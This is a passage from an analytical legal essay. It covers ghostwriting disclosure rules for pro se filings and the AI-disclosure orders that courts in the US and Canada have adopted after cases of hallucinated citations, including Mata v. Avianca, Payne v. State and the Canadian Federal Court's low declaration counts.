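The court's grievance committee found that she had breached her duty of candor, though it conceded that her help was not substantial. The judges rejected that finding. They held that disciplining her for dishonesty would require at least that she knew or should have known that she had to disclose her drafting, or that her silence might materially mislead the court. Their court had no rule or precedent on ghostwriting, and several ethics opinions allowed it. The petitions were too simple to confuse anyone, and nothing suggested that she had wanted an unfair advantage. The judges also thought her motive showed concern for her clients, but they did not discuss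 her hope of being hired.

Part of the judges' reasoning is weaker than it looks, because the two permissive opinions they described in detail came after the petitions, which the docket numbers date to 2004 to 2006. The American Bar Association issued its opinion in 2007, and the New York County association issued its own in 2010. When the petitions were filed, the New York City and New York State bars were telling lawyers to disclose, and the American Bar Association had not yet withdrawn its 1978 opinion. The result may still be right, because committees elsewhere, such as Maine's, had already accepted undisclosed drafting, and none of these opinions bound the lawyer.

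The judges disagreed with the Tenth Circuit about Rule 11, which that court had relied on in *Duran v. Carris*. They pointed out that the rule applies only in federal trial courts and requires the signature of the attorney of record, not of whoever drafted the paper.

The court cleared only "the ghostwriting now at issue" and did not say that a longer or more argumentative document would be acceptable. It still publicly reprimanded Liu for other failings, including letting clients' cases lapse. In the footnotes, the judges noted that a judge may have to withdraw from a case because of a connection to one of its lawyers, and cannot do so without knowing who the lawyers are. The ethics opinions they described had not discussed this problem. The judges recommended that the full court consider a rule on ghostwriting.

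This is a better example of materiality than the one Richmond, Faughnan and Matula chose. If a judge's sister drafted the petition, the judge should know, regardless of how well she wrote it or how generously anyone reads it. Only her name would reveal the connection, because a label such as "Prepared by Counsel" doesn't identify the drafter.

Bhojani described *Liu* as "absolute acceptance" of undisclosed ghostwriting, which is an exaggeration. He also objected, with some force, that an inquiry into each lawyer's state of mind would produce unpredictable results. Bhojani and Goldschmidt both credit the judges with the view that silence is honest so long as the client does not deny having had help, but in the passage they quote, the judges were summarising the American Bar Association's opinion.

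The judges thought other courts might soften their opposition in response to that opinion. Few federal courts had done so by 2018, when Goldschmidt counted *Liu* as the only exception. In *Kear v. Kohl's*, a 2012 Kansas case, a federal court held that a state rule permitting limited-scope work did not remove its concerns about candor, Rule 11 and generous reading.

### Four kinds of state rule

State authorities moved further. In *Liu*, the judges cited a 2010 survey by the law professor Ira Robbins, who found ten states that permitted undisclosed ghostwriting, three that permitted it with a label and ten that expressly prohibited it. In his 2018 article, Goldschmidt sorted court rules and ethics opinions into four types:

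- Eighteen jurisdictions, including Washington, D.C., did not require disclosure of the ghostwriter's identity.
- Nine required full disclosure of identity.
- Seven required it only if the help was "substantial" or "extensive", the test that descends from the 1978 opinion.
- Eight, according to his table, or nine, according to his text, required disclosure that a lawyer had helped but not who it was.

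He found no rule in another ten states. Some states appear under more than one type because their authorities disagree. New York appears three times, once each for its county, state and city bar associations. Robbins and Goldschmidt used different categories, so the rise from ten to eighteen is only a rough measure of change. Individual reversals are clearer evidence. Bhojani cites Connecticut's bar, which required disclosure of the lawyer's identity in 1998 but no disclosure in 2010.

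The "substantial help" test is the hardest to apply. Delaware's bar committee counted anything beyond general initial advice and help with filling out a first pleading as substantial. Kentucky's counted the preparation of any pleading, which leaves little distinction between substantial and lesser help. In 2008 a New Jersey committee looked at the purpose of the help. It required no disclosure from a nonprofit programme for people of limited means, but full disclosure if the lawyer or litigant was using secret help as a tactic to exploit judges' leniency. However, a judge might read the filings in both situations equally generously, and a lawyer who is deliberately exploiting that leniency seems unlikely to disclose the help.

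### Florida, Colorado and Virginia

In Florida, a lawyer who drafts a document for a pro se litigant does not have to sign it but must add the anonymous label "Prepared with the assistance of counsel", according to the official comment to the state's rule on limited representation. The ABA Journal's *Is there an ethical problem with attorneys ghostwriting for pro se clients?* says the label is meant to avoid a false impression that the client had no lawyer's help. In family cases, the state's procedure rule *12.040 Attorneys* instead requires the litigant to certify having received a lawyer's help with a document filed pro se.

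The label answers the charge of dishonesty with little burden. It helps the judge decide how generously to read the paper, but it doesn't show whom to question about it or how much the lawyer did. Thomas Ice, a lawyer in Palm Beach County, got tired of waiting for hours at foreclosure hearings and founded a firm that coaches litigants who represent themselves. For as little as $100 a month, the firm drafts motions, gets them filed and prepares clients for their hearings. Ice told the magazine in 2018 that he saw this as a remedy for poor access to justice. The firm had irritated a few judges and angered some opposing lawyers.

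Continuous help like this is much like what the lawyer did in the 1978 opinion, although Ice's clients have a label on their papers. A judge who reads "Prepared with the assistance of counsel" cannot tell whether a lawyer spent an hour on one motion or is directing the whole defense. Even the New York County association thought a lawyer who had in effect become litigation counsel might have to disclose that role.

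Colorado requires a litigant's papers to identify the lawyer who drafted them. An earlier version of its procedural rule, reproduced by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2024), required the lawyer's name, address, telephone number and registration number, and the lawyer had to tell the litigant to include them. The revised rule, printed in Colorado Lawyer's *Rule Change 2024(20)* (2024), adds an e-mail address and requires the lawyer to give the litigant a signed disclosure certification. According to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2024 Amendments to CRCP 11(b) and CRCCP 311(b)*, the scope of the lawyer's work must also be disclosed to the court and the other side.

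The new text expressly allows the lawyer to do this without filing a notice of limited appearance, the same arrangement Morgan had proposed in 1997. Colorado's judges know whom to call, and the lawyer doesn't have to take on the whole case. This addresses lawyers' fear that a name on a document will trap them in the case. Richard Cassidy, a Vermont lawyer who chaired an American Bar Association committee on legal services, explained in the ABA Journal's *Seeing Ghosts* that if naming the lawyer counts as an appearance, the lawyer usually needs the judge's permission to leave.

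A federal court may still fault a lawyer who follows the state rule. In a Colorado bankruptcy case from 2000, *In re Merriam*, the judge held that the state's permission for disclosed ghostwriting did not cancel the duty of candor, and ordered the ghostwriter to attend a meeting of creditors. Goldschmidt reported in 2018 that the federal trial court in Colorado had adopted the state's professional rules but left out the provision for limited representation.

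In 1988, Virginia's bar committee warned in Opinion 1127 that a lawyer who secretly drafted pleadings might be misrepresenting the facts to the court. A 2014 opinion overruled that warning. McGuireWoods' *LEO 1127*, an entry in the law firm's database of Virginia ethics opinions, summarises the later position that the ethics rules do not prohibit undisclosed help, although some courts do. California similarly permits undisclosed help through the court rule that lets a lawyer remain unnamed on a tenant's eviction answer.

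The federal court in eastern Virginia is one of the courts that require disclosure of ghostwriting. A lawyer there can anonymously draft a complaint for a client to file in a state court that has no rule against it. If the client files in the federal court instead, they must name the lawyer on the court's Ghostwriting Certificate.

Goldschmidt wants a uniform rule to end such conflicts. Under his proposal, a litigant could generally keep both the help and the lawyer's name confidential. An opponent who complained of unfair advantage would have to prove specific harm before a judge could order the name revealed or stop treating the litigant leniently. He makes an exception for good cause, such as a scurrilous filing. The burden of proof is the proposal's weak point, because the opponent would have to prove harm from the lawyer's help without being entitled to find out who the lawyer was or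 what the lawyer did.

### What the rules changed

There seems to be no direct evidence that any of these rules changed how many lawyers offer help or how judges treat the papers. Instead, the people who argue about the rules make confident but conflicting predictions.

The New York County association feared that compulsory disclosure would draw lawyers further into cases than they had agreed to go, reducing the supply of affordable help. In *Ethics of Ghost Lawyering* (2010), Allison Schoenthal, a partner at a large law firm, and Jeremy Feinberg, an ethics lawyer for New York's courts, thought instead that a clear duty to disclose the help, but not the lawyer's name, would encourage more lawyers to take part by protecting them from discipline. They also expected lawyers to do better work if the document showed that a lawyer had helped. Goldschmidt wrote that confusion among the existing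 rules "naturally has a chilling effect" on ghostwriting. None of them gave figures.

Bhojani predicted that most ghostwriters would be comfortable with an anonymous label, and his list of their reasons for hiding makes this plausible. Several fear becoming the attorney of record, which an anonymous label would not make them. Others worry about malpractice claims that a small fee does not justify, or about clients altering the document before filing it. The label gives some protection against these risks too, but a judge could still order the client to name the lawyer. Some clients tell the lawyer not to disclose, and any disclosure rule would override that instruction.

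Researchers could do a before-and-after comparison in Connecticut, where the bar dropped its disclosure requirement. They could count the lawyers offering limited-scope drafting in the years around 2010 and compare the change with that in a state whose rule stayed the same. They could also look for labelled papers in Florida's court files and check how judges ruled on them. They would need to estimate how many lawyers ignored the rule.

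The available figures do not show how judges respond to a label or a lawyer's name on a paper. Bhojani cites an American Bar Association survey of about 1,200 trial judges on the effects of the 2009 downturn. Sixty-two percent thought that litigants without lawyers fared worse. Asked for solutions, 73 percent chose more money for legal services and only 19 percent chose limited-scope work, which suggests that judges were not enthusiastic about such work. Goldschmidt examined 179 court opinions but did not report the judges' reactions by type of disclosure rule, and few of the opinions came from state courts, where these rules mainly apply. A Florida judge who sees "Prepared with the assistance of counsel" may read the paper more strictly, check it more carefully or treat it like any other.

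## American judges who require AI use to be declared

Federal judges complained about ghostwriting lawyers for three decades before an appeals court ruled against one, but they responded to AI within days. They were alarmed by *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline in federal court in New York. The plaintiff's lawyers had opposed a motion to dismiss by citing six nonexistent decisions, after one of them used ChatGPT for legal research. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers $5,000 and ordered them to send his ruling to their client and to every judge whom the fake decisions named as an author. According to *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, he found bad faith because the lawyers' explanations kept changing. One claimed to have done other research, although ChatGPT was the only source of his arguments. Castel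 relied on Rule 11 and on the professional rule against false statements to a court, which both apply regardless of who or what drafted the document.

The New York Times reported the story on May 27, before Castel had decided on a penalty. Three days later, Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first standing order on generative AI. A standing order is a judge's own rule for all cases in that judge's courtroom. Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023) reproduce the text in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, an article critical of such orders. The order required every lawyer and pro se litigant to file a certificate when first appearing in a case. The certificate had to state either that AI would draft no part of any filing, or that a human would check any AI-drafted text against printed reports or a traditional legal database.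 Starr would strike the filings of anyone who did not submit the certificate.

This certificate covers future filings, so a lawyer who promised in May to check any AI-generated text could file a brief in October without telling Starr whether a chatbot had drafted it. His order is therefore closer to a verification rule than to a disclosure rule.

On June 8, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes of the Northern District of Illinois required anyone who used generative AI for research or drafting to say so in the filing, name the tool and explain how they had used it. He added that he would still treat a signature as a statement by "living, breathing, thinking human beings" that they had read every authority they cited.

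### What a filer has to declare

A judge who knows which AI tool was used has a rough idea of the risk. In 2023, for example, a general chatbot was more likely to invent a case than software built for legal research. But the judge still doesn't know which sentences to check.

On the same day as Fuentes, Judge Stephen Vaden of the U.S. Court of International Trade ordered filers to identify the specific passages that AI had drafted and to certify that they had not exposed confidential business information by using the program. Vaden invited the other side to file any motion it thought the disclosure justified. Marked passages are the most useful disclosure for a reader who wants to check the text, but the hardest for an honest filer to provide. If a lawyer rewrites half of a chatbot's paragraph and asks the chatbot to polish the result, it is unclear what the lawyer should mark.

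The Northern District of Texas, where Starr sits, now has a court-wide compromise. According to Yeary, who surveyed AI orders for a blog on drug and device litigation, a brief must disclose the use of generative AI on its first page under a separate heading, but the party has to identify the AI-drafted parts only if the judge asks. In Manhattan, Judge John Cronan instead requires lawyers who used AI to state whether they checked its output and, if so, how, in detail. He probably learns more about a brief's reliability from this than he would from the name of a program.

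Other judges require filers to certify that they did not use AI. The Western District of North Carolina requires each filing to include a certificate that nobody used AI for the research, except AI built into standard legal research tools, and that a lawyer or paralegal checked every statement and citation. Two Ohio judges, Michael Newman and Christopher Boyko, ban AI from the preparation of filings. Boyko's *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, sets penalties that can include dismissal of the lawsuit. A litigant who has already used a chatbot can comply only by redoing the work without it, and so has a strong reason not to disclose having used it.

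A few judges require lawyers to keep records of their AI use as well as disclose it. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California requires lead trial counsel to certify that they have personally checked any AI-generated content. Her standing order, quoted in the court's *Oneto v. Watson* (2025), also requires lawyers to keep all their prompts in case they become relevant. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, in the same court, has a similar requirement.

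### Judge Wang's order

Judge Nina Wang of the federal trial court in Colorado had trouble finding out about lawyers' AI use before she wrote a rule on it. In 2025, two lawyers for Mike Lindell, the chief executive of the bedding company MyPillow, filed a brief with misquotations and nonexistent cases. At a hearing, she asked one of them whether generative AI had produced it. "Not initially," he began, according to her July sanctions order (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2025). According to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, she had noted earlier that he admitted using AI only when she asked. The brief also listed two men who appeared to be MyPillow's in-house lawyers, though neither had entered an appearance in the case.

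Wang's (2025) *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* took effect on December 1, 2025. Every filing must include a certification stating whether generative AI was used in preparing it. Everyone who contributed to the drafting must sign. If AI drafted any of the language, even if somebody later edited it, each of them must certify that a human personally reviewed that language for accuracy and that all the citations are to real authorities. Wang may strike a noncompliant filing without considering its substance, but the party can file a corrected version.

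Fuentes's rule requires a declaration only from lawyers who used AI, so a brief without one could mean that the lawyer had not used AI, had not read the rule or was hiding something. Wang's rule also requires lawyers to declare that they did not use AI, so a brief with no declaration is defective, and a lawyer who wants to hide AI use has to sign a false statement. A litigant who wants to hide a ghostwriter has to do the same on eastern Virginia's Ghostwriting Certificate.

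The signature requirement also applies to ghostwriting lawyers. If a lawyer drafts a complaint, even without AI, for a pro se litigant to file in Wang's court, the lawyer has "contributed to the drafting" and must sign the certification, which reveals both the help and the lawyer's name. The order doesn't mention ghostwriting, so this effect may be accidental. The requirement would have exposed the county attorney in *Johnson*, which the same court decided in 1994. The lawyer still vouches for much less than under Rule 11, because the certification covers only the use of AI and the checking of its output, not whether the claims have any legal or factual basis.

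Additional signatures may not produce more accountability. Because the reviewer can be "the filer or another human", a junior lawyer who wrote one section may have to certify that somebody else checked a different section. If five people sign and a case turns out to be fake, Wang may still have to ask which of them was supposed to look it up.

Her sample certificates also do not fully match the rule. The rule covers the use of AI in "preparing" a filing, but one sample says only that AI was not used "to draft" it. A lawyer who found cases with a chatbot and then wrote the brief alone could truthfully sign that sample, even though the rule seems to require disclosing the chatbot's use. The other sample names ChatGPT and says the client consented to its use, but the rule requires neither statement.

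### The case for declaring

The best argument for these orders is that they help judges and opposing parties decide which filings to check first. A judge does not have time to examine every citation with equal care, and the other side would have to pay its lawyers by the hour to do it. Yeary advises litigators to start with filings declared as AI-drafted, and describes an opponent's certification as a guide to challenging the filing and preparing a Rule 11 motion.

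Declarations help judges decide which filings to check only if the declared filings are riskier than the rest. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) reports on a panel of judges hosted by Everlaw, a company that sells AI software to lawyers. Judge Willie Epps of Missouri said there that he and his staff now examine filings "with a critical eye, even from the top law firms". A declaration adds little for a judge who does this. Requiring declarations could even do harm if a judge checks undeclared filings less carefully, because someone who doesn't check citations may not declare AI use either. Declarations also become less informative as more lawyers use AI for ordinary drafting.

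Declarations may help inexperienced filers more, because someone who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases learns this in time to check. Brescia (2024), in *New Governance and New Technologies*, describes even simple warnings as useful friction that makes litigants think twice before filing. A certificate creates more friction because the filer has to answer it. This probably matters most to pro se litigants, who have no colleagues to warn them. But a form that asked every filer to confirm that the cited cases exist would give much the same warning without asking about AI.

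Since June 2023, an early and broad order by Judge Michael Baylson of Philadelphia has required filers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they have verified every citation. In the 2025 case *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, summarised by Tort Talk (2025), a lawyer still gave him two citations that led to no identifiable decision. The lawyer said he had meant to replace a wrong citation with a proper one but had failed to. Baylson imposed sanctions. The order may have stopped other lawyers from making similar mistakes, but there would be no record of the mistakes they avoided.

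The third advantage is that a false declaration should be easier to punish than evasive silence. Lawyers caught with fake citations sometimes deny using AI. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, a case before the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from the western states, two lawyers blamed typographical errors and repeatedly denied that AI could have been responsible. The court found similar problems in their other cases and disciplined them. If they had also falsely certified that they had not used AI, the dishonesty would have been on record from the day of filing.

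Enforcing a disclosure rule against a lawyer who hides AI use still requires proof that the lawyer used it. Grossman, Grimm and Brown describe an experiment in which a detection tool wrongly attributed the writing of non-native English speakers to AI, and note that OpenAI withdrew its own detector because of its low accuracy. A citation to a nonexistent case is good evidence of AI use, but not proof. If the lawyer certified having checked every case, however, the citation proves that the lawyer either lied or checked badly. That certification is therefore the easiest part of the declaration to enforce, and a judge can require it from everyone.

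### Grossman, Grimm and Brown's objections

The main case against individual standing orders came within months of the first one, from Maura Grossman and Daniel Brown, professors at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge. They accepted that judges have the power to issue such orders but thought the orders unnecessary and harmful.

Critics of these orders argued mainly that existing duties are enough. A person who files fake cases has already violated Rule 11, and a lawyer who does so has also breached the professional duties of competence and candor. If the penalties for these violations did not deter people, the critics found it hard to imagine what a standing order would add.

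Judges have been able to punish lawyers for inaccurate filings under existing duties. In December 2025, a California appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,500 for fabricated quotations and misstated cases. According to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025), the judges held him responsible for the brief whether or not he had used AI. Judges can also require certification only from people who have already misled the court, which avoids burdening everyone else. In *Hanson*, a Colorado federal case described in the *AI Sanction Cases Archive* (2025), the court struck the plaintiffs' problematic filings and required them to verify their citations in detail in future ones.

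Existing duties have not reliably deterred people from misusing AI. By May 2026, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), which tracks AI rules and rulings, was adding 10 to 15 new decisions about AI misuse to its list every week. This is a serious problem for the claim that Rule 11 is enough. The number of hallucinated citations is evidence that lawyers need to check more carefully, but it does not show that requiring them to declare AI use would work better. Federal courts generally assign cases to judges at random, so researchers could test this by comparing the rate of hallucinated citations before judges with and without a disclosure order in the same court. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

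The objection about definitions has held up best. In 2023, the three authors asked whether a lawyer had to report using the writing assistant Grammarly or a research database with AI features. They predicted that most search engines and word processors would soon contain language models. Ballard Spahr (2024), another law firm, found that some orders referred to any use of AI and others only to AI-generated content, and that some covered research while others might not. Boyko's ban still exempts information from Google and Bing, although both now produce AI-written answers. Newman's ban now also exempts Microsoft's office software, according to Yeary.

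Even carefully drafted rules can leave lawyers unsure what to disclose. Judge Vernon Broderick in New York requires disclosure if AI helped in the "preparation" of a document and a further certification if it helped in the "drafting", but he requires no certification for research. The law firm Ropes & Gray could say only that this "could indicate" a duty to disclose every preparatory use except research. Officials trying to write AI rules for all federal courts have had the same difficulty. In November 2026, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that they were close to shelving the project amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI.

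Another concern is work product, the legal protection for a lawyer's preparatory materials and strategy. In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, a plaintiff objected to Wang's order on this ground and also argued that it compelled speech and denied him due process and equal protection. Wang rejected all of these arguments as "without merit" in April 2026. *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, defends her on the speech claim, noting that courts already make lawyers state word counts and who paid for certain briefs.

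That comparison is convincing for a statement that a lawyer used ChatGPT, which reveals almost nothing about strategy. It is less convincing for a detailed account of how the lawyer checked each authority, and least convincing for prompts, which might contain the lawyer's doubts about the client's case. The California judges who require lawyers to keep their prompts do not require them to file those prompts with every brief. The objection therefore supports limiting what lawyers must disclose, but gives little support for having no disclosure rule.

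Their last prediction, that the orders would deter people from using helpful tools, is the hardest to assess. By February 2024, other scholars shared this concern, particularly about people without lawyers, according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*. AI use has spread widely since then, so the orders cannot have deterred lawyers in general, but they could have deterred people in particular courtrooms or encouraged them to use AI without declaring it. Canada has more useful figures on compliance.

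Grossman, Grimm and Brown did not object to making pro se litigants disclose AI help, an exception that fits badly with the rest of their argument. They compared this requirement to state and local bar rules on ghostwriting. But Rule 11 applies to pro se litigants too, and these are the people they most hoped AI would help. The footnote to their comparison cites the American Bar Association's 2007 opinion, which found nothing unethical in undisclosed help from a lawyer. Their article contains a better argument for the exception, which is that they expected pro se litigants to rely on free chatbots, without the paid databases that lawyers use to check citations. Pro se litigants also have no professional licence to lose.

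### Withdrawals and new rules

The most prominent proposal for a disclosure requirement failed. In 2023, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed that filers certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a document or that a human had checked the result. Some lawyers thought this unnecessary and others thought it too weak, but Brescia describes practising lawyers' overall response as stiff resistance. The court announced in June 2024 that it would not adopt the rule, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026). The court had proposed little more than Starr already required, so lawyers probably objected to special rules for AI as much as to the burden of this one.

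Fuentes withdrew his requirement after almost a year. Law360 reports that he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome. His view carries some weight because he had read filings under a disclosure rule, but he is one judge, and he withdrew the rule before most of the later misuse cases.

Other courts kept adding rules. In August 2023, *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders* (2023), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, found only four judges with orders limiting the use of AI in filings. By February 2024, Law360 had counted 23 orders, issued by about 2 percent of more than 1,600 federal trial and magistrate judges. In July 2026, Ropes & Gray's tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, had 161 entries under "Requires Disclosure and/or Verification", 402 that suggested caution and five that prohibited AI.

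The figure of 161 is only a rough guide to how common disclosure rules are. The tracker covers state and federal courts and mixes standing orders with local rules and decisions in individual cases. It also puts disclosure and verification in the same category, so a judge who only tells lawyers to check their citations may be counted with one who makes them mark every AI-drafted sentence. Even so, the category contains at most about a fifth of the entries, which means that most American judges who have addressed AI have not required anyone to declare it.

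Some judges require disclosure only for evidence. In Cabarrus County, North Carolina, a revised order took effect four days after Wang's. According to RAILS (2026), a group that promotes responsible AI in legal services, parties there must disclose any use of AI to create, alter or analyse evidence, but not its use for drafting or research.

The judges of Cherokee County, Georgia, took the opposite course in October 2026 after a scandal in Clayton County. A jury there had convicted Hannah Payne of murder for killing Kenneth Herring, a driver she had followed from the scene of a minor accident, and she asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI to draft the briefs opposing Payne's request and a proposed order for the judge to issue. The judge denied the request in September 2025 in an order that Leslie had largely prepared.

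In March 2026, the justices of the Georgia Supreme Court asked Leslie whether the order's false citations had been in the version she submitted. She said she did not believe so. The court demanded a written explanation of nine citations that did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for. A week later, she acknowledged that she had used AI for the briefs and the proposed order without checking the citations. She identified twelve more bad citations in the trial briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her appeal brief.

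Land (2026) wrote the majority opinion in *Payne v. State*, in which the court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, required her to complete twelve extra hours of legal training, and admonished her and the district attorney's office. Two justices objected to the admonishment of the district attorney, who had apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies. The court also cancelled the order against Payne and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had prepared. It noted that it had no rule against responsible AI use. Leslie's violation was failing to verify what she filed, which the court could punish without a disclosure rule.

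WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026) reports that lawyers and self-represented litigants in Cherokee County must disclose any use of AI to prepare, draft or review a filing and certify that their citations are accurate. A similar rule in Clayton County might have prompted the trial judge to look up the cases before issuing the order, which would have saved Payne months of delay. This is the best example so far of what a declaration could achieve, but that benefit depends on Leslie declaring her AI use and on the judge then looking up the cases, because she could have certified the citations without checking them.

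The word "review" makes the Cherokee County rule unusually broad. A lawyer who writes a brief alone and then uses an AI tool to check it for nonexistent cases has to declare the use of AI, just as Leslie would have had to.

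## Canada's Federal Court and the declarations that did not come

Judges who require AI declarations rarely report how many they receive, but Canada's Federal Court has done so. It is a national trial court that mainly reviews federal government decisions, and most of its cases concern immigration. It has required declarations since December 2023 and received three or four in all of 2024.

### What a filer must declare

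According to Law360 Canada, courts in Manitoba and Yukon told parties in June 2023 to state how they had used AI. The Federal Court followed on December 20, 2023, when Chief Justice Paul Crampton issued a notice. As Pharma in Brief's *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings* (2024) explains, anyone who used AI to generate new content for a filed document had to declare it in the document's first paragraph. One sentence was enough, such as "Artificial intelligence (AI) was used to generate content in this document".

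That sentence doesn't tell a reader which parts to check, and it was unclear which uses of AI counted. Crampton addressed both problems on May 7, 2024, in the Federal Court's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), a revised notice that still applies. A filer now declares either the whole document or specific paragraphs, and the new sample declaration refers to "paragraphs 20-30". The duty arises when AI directly provided some of the content, so that its role "resembles that of a co-author". The notice exempts:

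- suggestions or criticism from AI about text that a person has already written, if that person considers the changes and makes them manually
- software that cannot generate new content, such as voice recognition
- the records that tribunals send to the court
- expert reports, because the court expects experts to disclose AI use under their own code of conduct.

A lawyer who takes over a case must make "best efforts" to find out whether the earlier documents contain AI-generated text.

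The notice applies to both lawyers and people who represent themselves. Lawyers already owe special duties to the court, but Crampton thought it unfair to place extra AI duties only on people without lawyers. He promised that the court would not draw an adverse inference from a declaration "in and of itself".

This is close to a pure disclosure rule. Crampton urged filers to check AI-generated content, but he did not make them certify that they had. According to the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025), when the court consulted lawyers in fall 2023, they resisted a requirement for senior counsel to sign off. Whoever signs a document is responsible for its accuracy with or without a declaration, much as under Rule 11.

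### Three or four in 28,000

CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* reported that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 declared AI use, a figure Crampton gave on a Canadian Bar Association podcast. He suggested that people were not using AI, did not know about the notice or were deliberately disregarding it.

Low use cannot be the whole explanation, because full compliance would mean that only about one filing in 7,000 contained AI-generated content. In *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025), Crampton says that more than half the room raises a hand when someone at a conference asks who uses AI. The bar association's minutes record a similar response at an immigration meeting. But a lawyer who raises a hand may use AI only to write e-mails or summarise documents, neither of which requires a declaration.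 *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* (Mach, 2026) reported in August that there was still too little data to say how widely litigants use AI.

The compliance rate therefore depends on an assumption about use. The table shows the result for four declarations among 28,000 filings.

| Assumed share of filings with AI content | Number of such filings | Share of them with a declaration |
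|---|---|---|
| 1% | 280 | about 1.4% |
| 5% | 1,400 | about 0.3% |
| 20% | 5,600 | about 0.07% |

Compliance was very poor under any of these assumptions, but the figure does not show whether a few hundred or several thousand people ignored the rule.

The 28,000 filings are also probably cases, not individual documents. CBA National reports more than 24,000 immigration filings that year, and according to the minutes, the court's other work is about 3,000 files a year. A case can involve several documents, each of which may need its own declaration, so compliance per document could be even lower than the table suggests.

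When so few people comply, a judge can learn almost nothing from the absence of a declaration. Suppose 20 percent of filings contain AI content and 1 percent of those include a declaration. Out of 1,000 filings, 200 would contain AI content, and two of those would have a declaration. Of the remaining 998, 198 would contain AI content, which is 19.8 percent. Finding no declaration in the first paragraph would therefore lower the judge's estimate only from 20 percent to 19.8 percent.

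If half of AI users declared their use, the chance that an undeclared filing contained AI content would fall to about 11 percent, and if nine in ten did, to about 2 percent. So a judge can be less wary of undeclared filings only if most AI users obey the rule. The judge can still examine declared filings more closely, but checking four cases a year does little to address AI use in the other 28,000.

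### Videos, then costs orders

The court first tried explaining the rule. On November 1, 2024, it posted YouTube videos by Justice Alan Diner in English and Justice Sébastien Grammond in French. Diner said the court had received only two declarations, one in each language (Schmitz, 2024, *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*). He told filers to ask whether AI was doing something they would once have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. Asking a chatbot for the leading cases requires a declaration, even if the filer confirms that every case exists. Using AI to translate a decision generally does too, but using it to check grammar does not.

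By the end of May 2025, the court had counted four or five declarations in total, so the videos can have produced about three at most. This seems to be the latest count available. Crampton said in October 2025 that there were still very few. The court did not take part in Mach's 2026 survey of Canadian courts, *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*.

The court then turned to penalties. In *Hussein*, an immigration case, a lawyer relied on several nonexistent decisions. Associate Judge Catharine Moore had to issue four directions before he admitted using generative AI. He said he had trusted a tool called Visto.ai and had not checked its references. In June 2025, Moore ordered him to pay $100 personally (Federal Court, 2025). She wrote that "the real issue" was "the failure to declare" his use of AI, not the use itself. She kept the amount low partly because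 he had apologised and had not charged his clients.

Moore also criticised the opposing party, the immigration minister, for not responding to any of the four directions. She wrote that if the minister's lawyers had noticed the fake cases, they should have told the court. Their failure to respond is a problem for the reasoning behind the notice, because Diner had said in his video that he hoped opposing counsel would do most of the checking. A declaration might have prompted the minister's lawyers to look up the cases, but they might still have stayed silent.

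*AI in Canada* (Reingold and Burns, 2025) reports that the court's June 2025 practice guidelines warned that undeclared AI use could lead to costs or contempt proceedings. In July, the Federal Court (2025) dealt with Munchang Choi, who was representing himself against Lloyd's Register Canada and had cited a nonexistent case called *Fontaine*. Choi admitted using AI for drafting and preliminary research, but said he had written down the wrong citation for a real case of that name. Justice Simon Fothergill did not accept this, because the real *Fontaine* had nothing to do with Choi's point about subpoenas.

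Choi had earlier given a labour tribunal more than 30 legal references, only two of which were accurate, and the tribunal had already told him about the notice. He made no declaration, even when an associate judge asked him to address the notice. Fothergill removed Choi's motion documents from the court file and ordered him to pay $500 in costs.

Amit Arora also represented himself, in a discrimination dispute with his former employer, Canadian National Railway. Canadian Lawyer's *Arora v. Canadian National Railway* summarises Associate Judge Kathleen Ring's January 2026 order. Arora had misstated the law and cited cases that do not exist, and Ring concluded that generative AI was the only logical explanation. Moore had called the missing declaration the real issue, but Ring considered Arora's failure to verify the material even more important. She ordered him to declare and verify any AI-generated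 content in his next main filing. Arora also had to pay $1,000, the ordinary costs of losing a motion.

Arora appealed, arguing among other things that Ring had unfairly held the AI problems against his credibility. The Federal Court (2026) dismissed the appeal in April. Justice Gleeson found that Ring had drawn no such inference and had imposed no penalty for the undeclared AI use.

The largest sanction may be from March 2026, when the court ordered an Indigenous fisheries organisation and its in-house lawyer to pay solicitor-client costs (Singh, 2026, *Federal Court imposes solicitor-client costs over AI-hallucinated case law filing*). These are meant to cover much more of an opponent's legal bill than ordinary costs do.

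In *Hussein*, *Choi* and *Arora*, judges discovered the undeclared AI use because of fake citations. The court does not seem to have penalised anyone for undeclared AI text that was accurate. A rule that only required filers to check their citations would have covered all three cases, and the same people would have been responsible. The notice gave Moore another reason to penalise the lawyer, but it did not make anyone else responsible.

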